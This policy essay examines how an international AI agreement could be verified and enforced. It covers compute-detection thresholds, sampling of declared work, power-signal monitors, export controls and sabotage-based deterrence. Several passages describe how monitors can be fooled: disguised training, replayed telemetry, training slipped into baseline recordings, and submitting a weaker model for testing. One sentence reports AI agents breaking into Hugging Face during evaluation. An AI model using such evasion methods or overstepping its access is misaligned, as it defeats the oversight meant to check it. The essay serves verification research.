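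To see how visible a secret project might be, suppose a developer wants to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 100 days, and each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of the peak speed of an H100. Each chip then performs about 3.5 × 10^21 operations in 100 days, so the developer needs about 29,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts a chip, including cooling and other equipment, the chips would draw about 40 megawatts. A very efficient developer that got 10^15 operations a second from each chip would need only about 12,000. The million missing chips would be enough for more than 30 of the 29,000-chip runs at once.

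Satellites would probably notice a 40-megawatt site. Koopmanschap and Barten describe an image classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size. A 10-megawatt data centre needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a fairly small building. At 1 megawatt it can use the same chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and at 0.1 megawatts it fits inside a 12-metre container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis and applies only to undisguised sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that operators could hide sites with the power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

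If better algorithms triple efficiency every year, the project would drop below the 10-megawatt mark after about 15 months. After two years, the developer could reach the same capability with about 3,200 chips and 4.5 megawatts. A run at the 10^24 FLOP ceiling in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would take only about 290 chips for 100 days, so inspectors could not enforce that limit by satellite even today. They would have to track chips from the factory and use satellites only as a supplement.

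### Checking what known chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, the operator can account for their time by recording all the work each chip has done. Inspectors then check that the record is accurate. If permitted work accounts for nearly every chip-hour, too few hours remain for a forbidden training run.

Inspectors can check an entry by repeating the work it records. Ansari describes a method in which the operator saves copies of a model's weights at regular points during training. Inspectors start from one copy, repeat the declared steps on the declared data, and check whether the result matches the next copy. They would have to allow for small numerical differences between machines, and a dishonest operator could try to exploit that tolerance. They would also be handling some of the operator's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart therefore want the checks to take place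 in a data centre that both sides trust, though they call this "a tall order".

Inspectors can detect violations by repeating only a sample of a developer's work. Suppose a developer hides a forbidden training run in 20 segments of work it claims is permitted, and each segment has an independent 10% chance of inspection. The chance that inspectors miss all 20 is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so they have about an 88% chance of catching at least one.

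This probability is high for inspecting only a tenth of the work, but it assumes that inspectors always recognise a false segment. If they recognise only half of the false segments they inspect, the probability falls to 64%. Even if they recognise all of them, it falls to 41% if the developer can fit the forbidden work into five segments. Inspectors must also choose segments unpredictably, since a developer who knows which ones they will pick can hide the work in the others.

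The same reasoning works for very large numbers of records. If a fraction p of them is false and inspectors check k at random, they find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that 3,200 checks would expose misreporting of 0.1% with 96% confidence. The number of checks needed doesn't grow with the size of the data centre, although 0.1% of a larger data centre's work is more computation.

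If no verification method gives enough assurance, the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires the operator to switch the chips off, and inspectors keep checking that they stay off. Confirming that a chip is off is much easier than finding out what it is computing. The rule also gives operators a reason to help develop better checks, because they can't use chips whose activity can't be verified.

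### Testing the right model

A developer that wants to pass an evaluation could submit a weaker model than the one it uses. Inspectors can rule this out by comparing cryptographic hashes of the two models' weights. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the hash. If the weights tested and the weights in daily use have the same hash, they are the same model.

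Both sides must trust the machine that computes the hash and runs the test. One option is a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a chip that runs only approved code and hides the data from the machine's owner. Testers would not see the weights, and the developer could not interfere with the test. Nvidia's H100 has one. But Ansari reports that current versions do not support work spread over several AI chips, and that Intel's older technology for ordinary processors has had repeated security failures.

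Testing the authentic model also doesn't guarantee an informative result. OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute both tested the real Astra and formed very different impressions of how it behaves. Two governments would therefore have to agree on what to test for, as well as which model to test.

### Six layers of evidence

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, combines the possible checks into six layers. If states built every layer fully, each could verify compliance by itself, so a cheating state would have to defeat all six.

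| Layer | Who observes what | How a cheat gets caught | Readiness | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log their own activity, and inspectors analyse the logs confidentially | The logs don't match the declared work | Basic features exist, but not versions that could resist a state | Code, data and weights, if a chip has a back door |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept data passing between chips | The declared work cannot explain the traffic | Designs | Everything the chips exchange, unless the device passes on only hashes |
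| Analogue sensors | Inspectors measure power or similar signals and re-run samples of declared work | The work is not reproducible, or doesn't account for the power | Small laboratory tests | The model's design, plus weights and data during re-runs |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations to inspectors | Someone who knows speaks up | Could start soon | Whatever the employee knows |
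| Interviews | Inspectors question employees | Their accounts conflict with each other or with the records | Could start soon | Employees' knowledge and identities |
| National intelligence | Each state's agencies use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | An agency finds a hidden site or project | In use for other purposes | Anything the agencies can reach |

The chip layer could give the most precise picture, but states may not trust the chips. China and the United States would each have to believe that the other's companies had not added a back door. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey which concluded that no single inspection technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. A manufacturer also can't repair a flaw in the silicon after selling the chip.

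Ansari cites an estimate that governance features built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. If efficiency tripled every year for five and a half years, the shortest total in that estimate, the project that needs 29,000 chips would need only about 70. Efficiency may well not keep tripling for that long, but the calculation shows the risk of waiting for ideal hardware. Scher and Thiergart describe a faster option: enclosing an existing chip and a small security processor in a case that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. They estimate that this would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install.

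The layers that rely on people are available sooner. Their strength depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If each of 100 people had an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would report it would be 87%. Real decisions are not independent, because the same threat can silence everyone. These layers would probably work less well in a country that punishes informants harshly, and a rival government would know that.

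Intelligence agencies can monitor a country without its permission, but they are often reluctant to show their evidence because it might expose a source. Other governments then have to decide whether to believe an accusation they can't check. If inspectors repeat a sample of the country's work and it fails the check, that is much better evidence for convincing other governments.

### What the tests of 2026 found

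Researchers have begun to test whether inspectors could recognise training from physical signals. The cheapest source is telemetry, the readings a chip already reports about its power, temperature and activity. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, identified training with about 98% accuracy across nine types of chip. In their hardest case, where the operator disguised the training, detection fell to 43%. A more basic weakness is that the operator controls the software that reports telemetry, and could replay readings from permitted work while the chip did something else.

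An outside sensor avoids that problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200, a newer Nvidia chip. They recorded 17 AI models in training and in inference (running a finished model to produce answers), along with 25 tasks unrelated to AI. A classifier told the three kinds of work apart with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. Training stood out mainly because each step ends with an update to the weights, which briefly lowers the chip's power use.

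They then tried four disguises. The most effective mixed ordinary inference with low-rank adaptation, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. A classifier trained without examples of this disguise detected it 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule to check for the power dip raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so other states would have more time to find the project even if a disguise worked.

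*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that flags anything that differs from recordings of permitted work, instead of learning what training looks like. This makes evasion harder, because a cheat has to imitate the declared work closely. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between stretches of declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

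At the observed rate, 29,000 chips with a probe each would produce about 3,300 false alarms an hour. The rate is very uncertain because it comes from a single false alarm, but inspectors could not investigate anything close to that many alarms by hand. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an inquiry but does not prove a violation.

The monitor can also fail without anyone noticing. Inspectors need recordings of permitted work to set the alarm threshold, and an operator might secretly train a model during those recordings. When Kimpson added 18 short samples of training to 340 of permitted work, the monitor entirely missed one run in which training shared the chip with inference. It still raised no alarms on permitted work and flagged ordinary training more than 99% of the time, so an inspector who tested it only on these would have thought it was working.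 Inspectors therefore have to supervise the first recordings and test the monitor with well-disguised training.

Measuring how much computation a chip does is harder than recognising the type. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much a cheat could hide from a perfect power meter. The energy an operation uses depends on the numbers involved, their format and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. It can do the declared work cheaply and spend the energy it saves on hidden work. The most it can hide within the energy budget is

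((r₁ − r₀) × D + E) / h,

where D is the number of declared operations, r₁ and r₀ are the highest and lowest plausible energy costs of each, E is the uncertainty about energy for cooling and idling, and h is the lowest energy cost of a hidden operation. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

With measurements from Nvidia's A100 chips, the upper limit on hidden work was 1.16 times the machine's full capacity for declared work. It can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format. A real operator might not reach this worst case, but a schedule the researchers designed hid at least 0.41 times that capacity. When inspectors had extra powers, including the power to re-run the declared work, the limit fell to 0.059. If the 29,000-chip cluster's capacity is 10^26 operations over 100 days, that would still leave room for about 6 × 10^24 hidden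 operations, six times the ceiling in the draft by Scher and colleagues. A power meter alone therefore could not enforce so low a ceiling in a large data centre that stayed in use.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), by the same three researchers, examines the use of a meter on the power supply to a whole data centre. Chips that train a model together alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, which gives their power use a rhythm. In simulations, a detector that followed this rhythm caught at least 96% of undisguised training. The best disguise, which varied the amount of work in each step, hid up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the detector caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small-scale training, the disguise required 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result.

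These results are encouraging for laboratory work, but they are far from a working inspection system. The probe studies each used one chip, and Kimpson's model had 168 million weights, tiny by frontier standards. The study of whole data centres used no measurements from a real one. Kimpson also did not test a disguise adapted to his detector, which a state with a large budget would use.

### Inspection without giving away secrets

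An inspection that reveals enough to catch cheating may also reveal information that would help a rival. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this the main obstacle to arms control. A visit to count missiles, for example, also reveals where they are. If no form of inspection can assure others that a state is complying without endangering that state, rivals may keep arming even though a deal would leave both better off.

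Nuclear inspections often avoid exposing secrets by measuring things that reveal little. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measure nuclear material, seal containers and install cameras, none of which requires them to see a weapon's design. Under New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, the host could cover its warheads while inspectors counted them. Politics can still disrupt well-designed inspections. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control and the Impact of the Russia-Ukraine War*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, recounts that Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process in 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine.

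The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no provision for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its weapons programme, partly behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a violation but could not prove it. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Human sources eventually exposed the cheating, but violations of an AI agreement would have to be detected in far less than 17 years.

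States later tried to add inspections to the convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors could expose its biodefence work and companies' trade secrets without reliably catching cheats. Inspection is harder in biology because the same equipment can produce vaccines and weapons, so an inspector has to look closely to tell which is being made.

AI resembles biology more than warheads because it has valuable civilian uses as well as military ones. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) points out that states want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones. The same chips can serve customers in the morning and train a forbidden model in the afternoon. Counting the chips reveals little about a company's work, but it also doesn't show whether the company is cheating. Checks that would show this need much closer access to its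 code, data and weights.

Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device to ease this conflict. It sits on the cables between a data centre and the outside world and computes a hash of everything that passes through. Inspectors receive only the hashes. Later they choose some of these at random, and the operator must send the matching data to a secure facility. The facility re-runs the work and checks whether it complied. The operator can't substitute other data, because the hash would not match. The operator can also monitor what the device sends to the inspectors, so it doesn't have to trust them to take only hashes.

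Nobody has built the device, though its designers expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. It is meant to stop the operator from secretly getting the results of forbidden work out of the data centre. It would not stop the work itself, and it would work only if guards ensure that there is no other connection and that nobody carries out a storage drive.

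Even a current probe can reveal too much about a model. Gargiulo and Kulp mention studies that recovered a model's design or weights from physical signals. But their own classifier worked almost as well after they reduced the number of measurements by a factor of 256, so inspectors might be able to give up most of the detail and still recognise training. Someone would have to test whether the coarser signal protects the model, and the operator's own security staff would be well suited to do it.

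### What compute checks miss

Checks on large amounts of compute provide little information about research, because a team can try out a new training method on a few chips. Baker and colleagues designed their verification layers for thousands of chips running for months, so the layers mostly don't cover small experiments. Chip records would rarely reveal forbidden research, but employees could report it.

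Training can also be spread across several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres. They suggest restricting the connections between groups of, for example, 128 chips. Each group could still send answers to users, but not the much larger volume of data that chips normally exchange during training. Better training methods are making this restriction less effective. Ansari notes that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are small, so the restriction would still be useful for now, particularly alongside a registry of chips.

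Someone who steals a model's weights doesn't need to train their own model, so Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping the weights inside a secure, closely monitored data centre.

Developers can also get around a compute threshold by making a model more capable without a large new training run. Ansari lists several ways to do this: fine-tuning an existing model, training a smaller model on a larger one's answers, and using more computation for each answer. An agreement could count some of this work towards its limit, but inspectors would then have to check much smaller computing jobs.

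The most serious gap concerns models that a company runs internally. Monitors that look for hidden training count inference as harmless, yet AI agents are doing inference when they write code, run experiments or attack computers. OpenAI's agents were being evaluated, not trained, when they broke into Hugging Face, so even a perfect monitor for forbidden training would have raised no alarm. Reinforcement learning makes training and inference harder to tell apart. The model spends much of its time attempting tasks, with updates to its weights in between, which resembles the disguise that Gargiulo and Kulp found hardest to detect. Neither their tests nor Kimpson's included reinforcement learning.

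Network taps and chip logs could cover inference as well as training, but inspectors would then need rules about what a model may do and a way to recognise a breach among millions of ordinary tasks.

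## What happens when someone breaks the rules

Inspectors who discover a hidden training run can report it, but someone else has to stop it or punish the violator. Enforcement covers both the consequences of a detected breach and the power to impose them. An AI agreement would need penalties that outweigh the advantage of cheating, and governments able to apply them before the violator gains that advantage.

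### How heavy a penalty must be

A penalty deters cheating if the chance of detection (p) times the penalty (F) exceeds the gain from cheating (G), or pF > G.

In the first case of the two-developer race, each developer values a rival's win at only 40. A developer gains 8.7 points by racing against a restrained rival. If inspectors have a 50% chance of catching it, the penalty must exceed 8.7 / 0.5 = 17.4 points to deter racing. If the rival is already racing, the gain is 12.2 points and the penalty must exceed 24.4.

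| Chance of detection | Penalty needed if the rival restrains itself | Penalty needed if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87 | 122 |
| 25% | 34.8 | 48.8 |
| 50% | 17.4 | 24.4 |
| 90% | 9.7 | 13.6 |

With a 50% chance of detection, a penalty of 20 points would keep each developer restrained as long as the other was, but would not stop it from racing once the other had started. The prisoner's dilemma would become an assurance game, so an agreement could last for years and then collapse after one breach. A penalty of 25 points would keep a developer restrained even after the other had started racing.

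Harsher punishment cannot fully make up for poor inspection. A developer that races against a restrained rival expects 75.2 points, and a disaster counts as 0, so a penalty of more than 75.2 points would leave the developer worse off than a disaster would. If the chance of detection is below about 12%, even taking away all 75.2 points would not deter it. If its rival is racing too, deterrence requires a chance of detection of at least about 25%.

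The condition assumes that other governments always act on what they detect and that the cheat keeps its gain. If those governments act only half the time, the required penalty doubles. If they stop the project in time, the cheat also loses its gain, and the condition becomes pF > (1 − p)G. At 50% detection, the penalty then has to be just above 8.7 points, half of what would otherwise be required.

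### Acting before it is too late

Breakout time is how long a party needs to gain a decisive result after it starts to breach a limit. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where it usually means the time a state needs to produce enough material for a bomb. Enforcement works only if detection, attribution, decision and action together take less time than breakout. A state that has already gained a decisive advantage can ignore the penalty, so p should count only breaches that inspectors find in time.

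Suppose a state secretly starts a 100-day training run on 29,000 chips, and the finished model would give it a decisive advantage. Inspectors need 30 days to notice the run and 14 to establish who is responsible. Governments then take 30 days to agree on a response and 14 to carry it out, so they stop the run on day 88. If better algorithms make training three times as efficient, the run takes only 33 days, and the same response comes 55 days after the model is finished.

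Automated AI research could shorten breakout time in this way, because AI agents could find better algorithms much faster than people do and use each improvement to speed up the next. Hendrycks and Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that a country that fully automated its AI research might turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. One reason, according to MIRI's head Malo Bourgon in Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), is that countries and companies are often limited by how many people can do a certain kind of work, and superintelligence would remove that limit.

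According to Hendrycks and Khoja, their critic David Abecassis thinks automated research could reach superintelligence in days to weeks. They say most projections range from months to years, but don't name the projections. Even with superintelligence, gaining a decisive advantage might take longer, because new weapons have to be built and tested, though a cyberattack wouldn't require any manufacturing.

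Existing enforcement would be too slow for much of that range. Megaspeed is a Singapore company that the US suspects of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024, and Nvidia put it on a "no sell" list in June 2025. But Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments for eight months. Nvidia says it had the department's permission. The government confirmed a criminal investigation in November 2026, at least 22 months after the department began investigating, but announced no charges. The comparison is a little unfair because prosecutors need stronger evidence than a government needs for an embargo, but enforcement of an AI agreement would have to be many times faster.

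### What other states could take away

The table lists the main instruments available against a state, or a company it protects. Fines and licences work mostly within a country.

| Instrument | What the violator loses | How quickly it could work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of chips and chip-making equipment | Growth in its computing power | Months to years | Chips it already has keep working |
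| Limits on remote access | Computing power it rents abroad | Days, if the data centre cooperates | Customers can hide who they are |
| Trade and financial sanctions | Markets, supplies and credit | Months | They also hurt the states that impose them |
| Exclusion from shared benefits | Access to other members' models and data centres | Days | A state about to win may not care |
| Threatened sabotage | The project itself | Possibly days | It could start a war |

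Shared benefits deserve more attention than they get as a way to deter cheating. If a state relies every day on an alliance's data centres for its hospitals and businesses, the other members can punish it by withdrawing access, without having to win a trade dispute. In the race example, benefits worth 25 points to each developer would deter cheating if there were a 50% chance of detection, provided that an expelled developer lost all of them. The threat of expulsion would work best on middle powers, because the leading states supply most of the benefits and would lose less by being expelled.

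Sanctions are harder to reserve for AI because governments also use them in other disputes. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that in late November 2026 Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on China over excess manufacturing capacity. The threat of a tariff over AI is a weaker deterrent to a country that already faces one for another reason.

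### Why the chip supply chain has chokepoints

Making an advanced chip takes a designer, a factory, the machines inside the factory, and a company that packages the finished silicon. At some of these steps, only one or a few companies can do the work, because a new factory costs billions of dollars, engineers need years to gain the experience, and there are too few customers to support many competitors. Since a violator needs every step, an enforcer can stop it by controlling just one.

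The United States applies its export rules to advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rules still apply after a foreign company builds these chips into a server.

Denying chips is a slow penalty, however. A state that already has 29,000 chips can finish its 100-day run even if the US blocks the next delivery. Chip denial is better at keeping a violator from scaling up over several years.

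### The export rule of November 2026

The US rule of 16 November is a useful test of this method of enforcement, although there is no AI agreement for it to enforce. The US already banned sales of its most advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent them in other countries. The new rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives companies based in China, or in certain other countries such as Russia and Iran, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 H100 chips.

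If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 750 chips could perform about 2.6 × 10^24 operations in 100 days. That is about a fortieth of a 10^26-operation training run, but well over the ceiling in MIRI's draft agreement. To assemble 29,000 chips without a licence, a Chinese company would need to rent the maximum from 39 separate data centres, but they would count as one under the rule if the company linked them to train one model.

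The rule also applies to chips that are already installed. A foreign data centre that starts renting out too much computing power to Chinese companies needs authorisation. Those that did so before the rule have 90 days from 19 November, until mid-February, to get a licence. Three months is reasonable for changing contracts, but under an AI agreement it would give a violator time to complete nine-tenths of the 100-day run in the earlier example.

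Exporters must find out who a data centre's customers are and who controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the department presumes that the exporter knew about the forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). This is probably the most useful idea in the rule, because exporters can no longer defend themselves by saying they didn't know. MIRI's draft agreement similarly requires chips to stay off if nobody can verify what they are doing.

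Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, unless the customer is an American company that meets the reporting requirements. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates. The rule also requires factories to get a licence before handing over certain advanced chips if the US has not approved or authorised the designer. That makes it harder for a Chinese company to order chips through a front company, but it also disrupts the business of legitimate designers, for example in Israel.

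According to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower export status, and the companies involved could be placed on the Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a licence to buy American goods. An agreement would need similar penalties, because a violator rarely buys its chips directly.

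The rule has gaps. Chinese companies may still rent unlimited computing power for systems that only recommend products or content, and use data centres inside the United States. The second exception makes some sense, because American officials can investigate a data centre in Virginia more easily than one in Malaysia. The rule also formally rescinds the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which covered model weights as well as chips but which the government never enforced.

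### Smuggling and Chinese chips

The Institute for Progress had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from overseas rental and another 7% from smuggled chips, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). If that is right, the overseas rental targeted by the rule would supply more than four times as much computing power as smuggling. But China would still have about 60% of the forecast total even if both sources disappeared, and companies that can no longer rent chips may try harder to smuggle them.

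Smuggling is already a big business. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with diverting at least $2.5 billion worth of AI servers to China. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports that they allegedly used fake equipment to fool an American inspector. Inspectors therefore need to check that servers are real as well as count them. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* puts the total at 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration. These figures show that prosecutors are active, but not what share of the smuggling they catch, which is what matters for deterrence.

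How long the chokepoint lasts also depends on China's own chipmakers. The best Nvidia chip China may buy under licence is the H200, which is not Nvidia's most advanced. Treasury Secretary Bessent said in November, according to The Straits Times, that China was ordering few H200s while it built its own supply chain. He thought that supply chain was "probably many years behind". Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong told Bloomberg that China's priority is to wean itself off the US within two to three years. Bessent has a political interest in saying that the controls work, and Wong was describing a goal, so neither remark is good evidence of what Chinese factories can make.

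China seems to be moving towards supplying its own chips, but it is less clear when it will be able to do without foreign ones. Shares in its largest chip manufacturer rose by as much as 9% after the rule, as investors bet on more demand for Chinese chips. Each time Washington restricts chip supply, it gives China another reason to develop its own. States that want to use chip supply to enforce an agreement would weaken that leverage by using it in a trade conflict first.

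### China's answer

China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures on 17 November, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. China has chokepoints of its own, since it produces about 80% of the world's natural graphite and 99% of its primary gallium, which is used in semiconductors and military equipment. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reports that Chinese export controls helped make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war.

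China's suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the US was about to expire, and China could have retaliated by letting the ban resume. Instead, on 24 November, it extended the suspension, but only until 27 January. China still requires licences and forbids sales to American military users. The short extension lets China keep threatening a ban without the drawbacks of imposing one, and the wider trade truce expires even earlier, on 10 January.

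The threat also had some effect before the rule. Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that Trump suggested the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. If Trump is right, the US knew about a suspected violation and delayed its response to protect its relationship with China. Governments in an AI agreement would face the same temptation, probably more often, since every penalty would put the agreement itself at risk.

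The chip controls also give China no reason to slow its AI development, because they apply whether or not it shows restraint. A penalty deters only if the other side can avoid it by complying. The controls could support an agreement if the US promised to relax some of them while China kept to the limits and to restore them after a breach. The US would have to give up part of its advantage in advance, which it has so far refused to do.

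### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Some strategists expect states to enforce limits on each other without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM). Under this deterrence regime, states threaten to sabotage any rival project that seems close to superintelligence.

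They reason that a state with sole control of superintelligence might be able to dominate all other states and even overcome their nuclear deterrents. Its rivals could not rely on a promise to use it peacefully, so they would want to disable the project before it succeeded. They probably could, because frontier AI needs huge data centres that are easy to spot. If every state expects this, none has much to gain from seeking sole control.

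The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, but where nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore think it doesn't matter much whether the victim can tell who sabotaged it. They want states to agree on graduated responses, talk regularly about what would provoke them, and open their projects to verification.

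Critics doubt that sabotage would deter a determined state. Iskander Rehman and his colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that a state loses about as much by halting a project voluntarily as by losing it to an attack. In terms of the deterrence condition, sabotage removes the gain but adds little penalty, so a state loses only what it has spent and may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a racing state would have to spend heavily on protecting itself, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions. They seem right about the delay, though a rich government might consider the protection worth paying for.

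Red lines are another difficulty. In *Refining MAIM*, MIRI calls them unclear and impossible to monitor, and doubts that threats to enforce them are credible. Wildeford similarly argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the lines were clearer for nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a line at fully automated AI research, but add that deterrence can work without precise lines. They write that the US has hinted it might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and that nobody has tested exactly where that threshold is.

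The analogy is weak because everyone would notice if the American power grid failed. By contrast, companies hand research over to AI gradually, and a government could claim at every stage that people were still in charge.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that MAIM's proponents underestimate how hard it is to see a rival's progress. A state might miss a real bid for superintelligence or attack a harmless data centre by mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is dangerous in any AI race and that their proposals would improve visibility. They are right that the danger exists without MAIM, but MAIM depends more heavily on good intelligence than most policies because it calls for sabotage on suspicion.

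Escalation is the most serious objection. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to sabotage, only the threat of missile attacks would remain. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. They also think a state with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals by other means.

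That advice conflicts with much of what containment requires. Developers are supposed to guard their model weights against foreign spies and keep their own AI agents from breaking out. A state could protect the weights while leaving the buildings and power supply exposed, but many security measures protect weights and facilities alike. Few governments would be willing to explain to voters why they had left a national project open to attack.

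MAIM is more convincing as a prediction than as a policy. States that fear a rival's superintelligence will probably consider sabotage, whether or not anyone recommends it. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves hope the danger will push governments towards verification, and see MAIM as a way to gain a few years until a more stable arrangement exists.

### If the strongest state cheats

An agreement needs a way to respond if the United States breaks it, since the country leads in frontier models and controls much of the chip supply. US officials would decide whether to apply US export rules, and they could hardly use them against American laboratories. Congress or the courts could object, but a president who wanted to break the limits could classify the project.

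The Netherlands and Taiwan, home to ASML and TSMC, could in principle stop supplying an American project that broke an agreement. But both rely on the US for their defence, and American senators have proposed compelling the Netherlands and Japan to match US export restrictions. China could act more independently by withholding minerals, which has worked before, though only in a trade dispute. However, a state that expected to have superintelligence within months could probably manage on its stocks of gallium.

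The quickest penalty is for the rival to start racing too. In the two-developer example, a developer that keeps to the agreement expects 66.5 points, one that races alone expects 75.2, and each gets 49 if both race. If points build up evenly over time, which is a rough simplification, a violator gains only if it can race alone for more than two-thirds of the contest. If the rival notices and responds sooner, the violator ends up worse off than if it had kept to the agreement, without any court or embargo.

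This works because the two developers in the example are equally strong. A state with a long lead has much less to fear from a rival that resumes racing, since the rival may never catch up. The American lead over China is only months, so China's threat to resume can still deter the United States. Extending that lead, as the Institute for Progress recommends, would weaken the one penalty that China could impose immediately and alone.

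## Whether the character of decision-makers matters

Officials must decide to impose any penalty in an AI agreement, and a dangerous training run continues unless someone with authority stops it. The character of these people may therefore matter. After a critical magazine profile of Sam Altman, a columnist for The Brussels Times wrote that the question of trust in AI now covered not only the systems but also the people who own and control them.

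### The argument from discretion

Discretion is the freedom to decide a matter that the rules leave open. The argument that character affects containment has four steps:

1. Rules leave discretion. The White House Accord, for example, leaves each company to decide which controls count as "robust".
2. Discretion is greatest when a case is new and urgent, because nobody wrote a rule for it and there is little time to consult anyone.
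3. Few people hold it. They include a handful of founders and executives, a few ministers and two presidents.
4. Traits such as honesty, self-restraint and willingness to hear bad news affect how these people use it.

Character here means the ways a person tends to behave across many situations and over years. It differs from competence, which is knowledge and skill, and from good intentions, which concern the results a person wants. A chief executive could understand AI well and want it to be safe, but still get angry with employees who bring bad news. The employees would learn to keep quiet, and the company would find its mistakes late.

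In many cases in 2026, a few people made urgent decisions under vague rules. The claim that decision-makers' traits matter in such cases needs more evidence. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) tested a broader version of this claim by studying 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accident. The timing of such deaths is close to random, so a change in the economy afterwards probably comes from the change of leader. Growth shifted more than usual after these deaths, and the effect was strong in autocracies but not clearly present in democracies. The paper estimates that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth.

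This fits the argument well, since leaders mattered most where they had the fewest constraints. But Jones and Olken could not separate the effect of a leader's character from that of competence or political views, and they studied economic growth, which is very different from the safety of a training run.

### What studies of chief executives found

Research on companies comes closer to measuring traits. In *Who Makes Acquisitions?*, Malmendier and Tate (2008) studied the chief executives of 394 large American companies between 1980 and 1994. They classified them as overconfident if they kept valuable stock options until the last year before expiry, even though a cautious person would have cashed some in earlier. Overconfident chief executives had 65% higher odds of making an acquisition. If the others had a 10% chance in a given year, an overconfident one would have about a 15% chance. Investors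 also reacted worse to their deals, with share prices falling by an average of 0.9% on announcement, compared with 0.12% for the others.

People who kept their options did not generally profit from it, so Malmendier and Tate doubt that they were acting on inside knowledge that the shares would rise.

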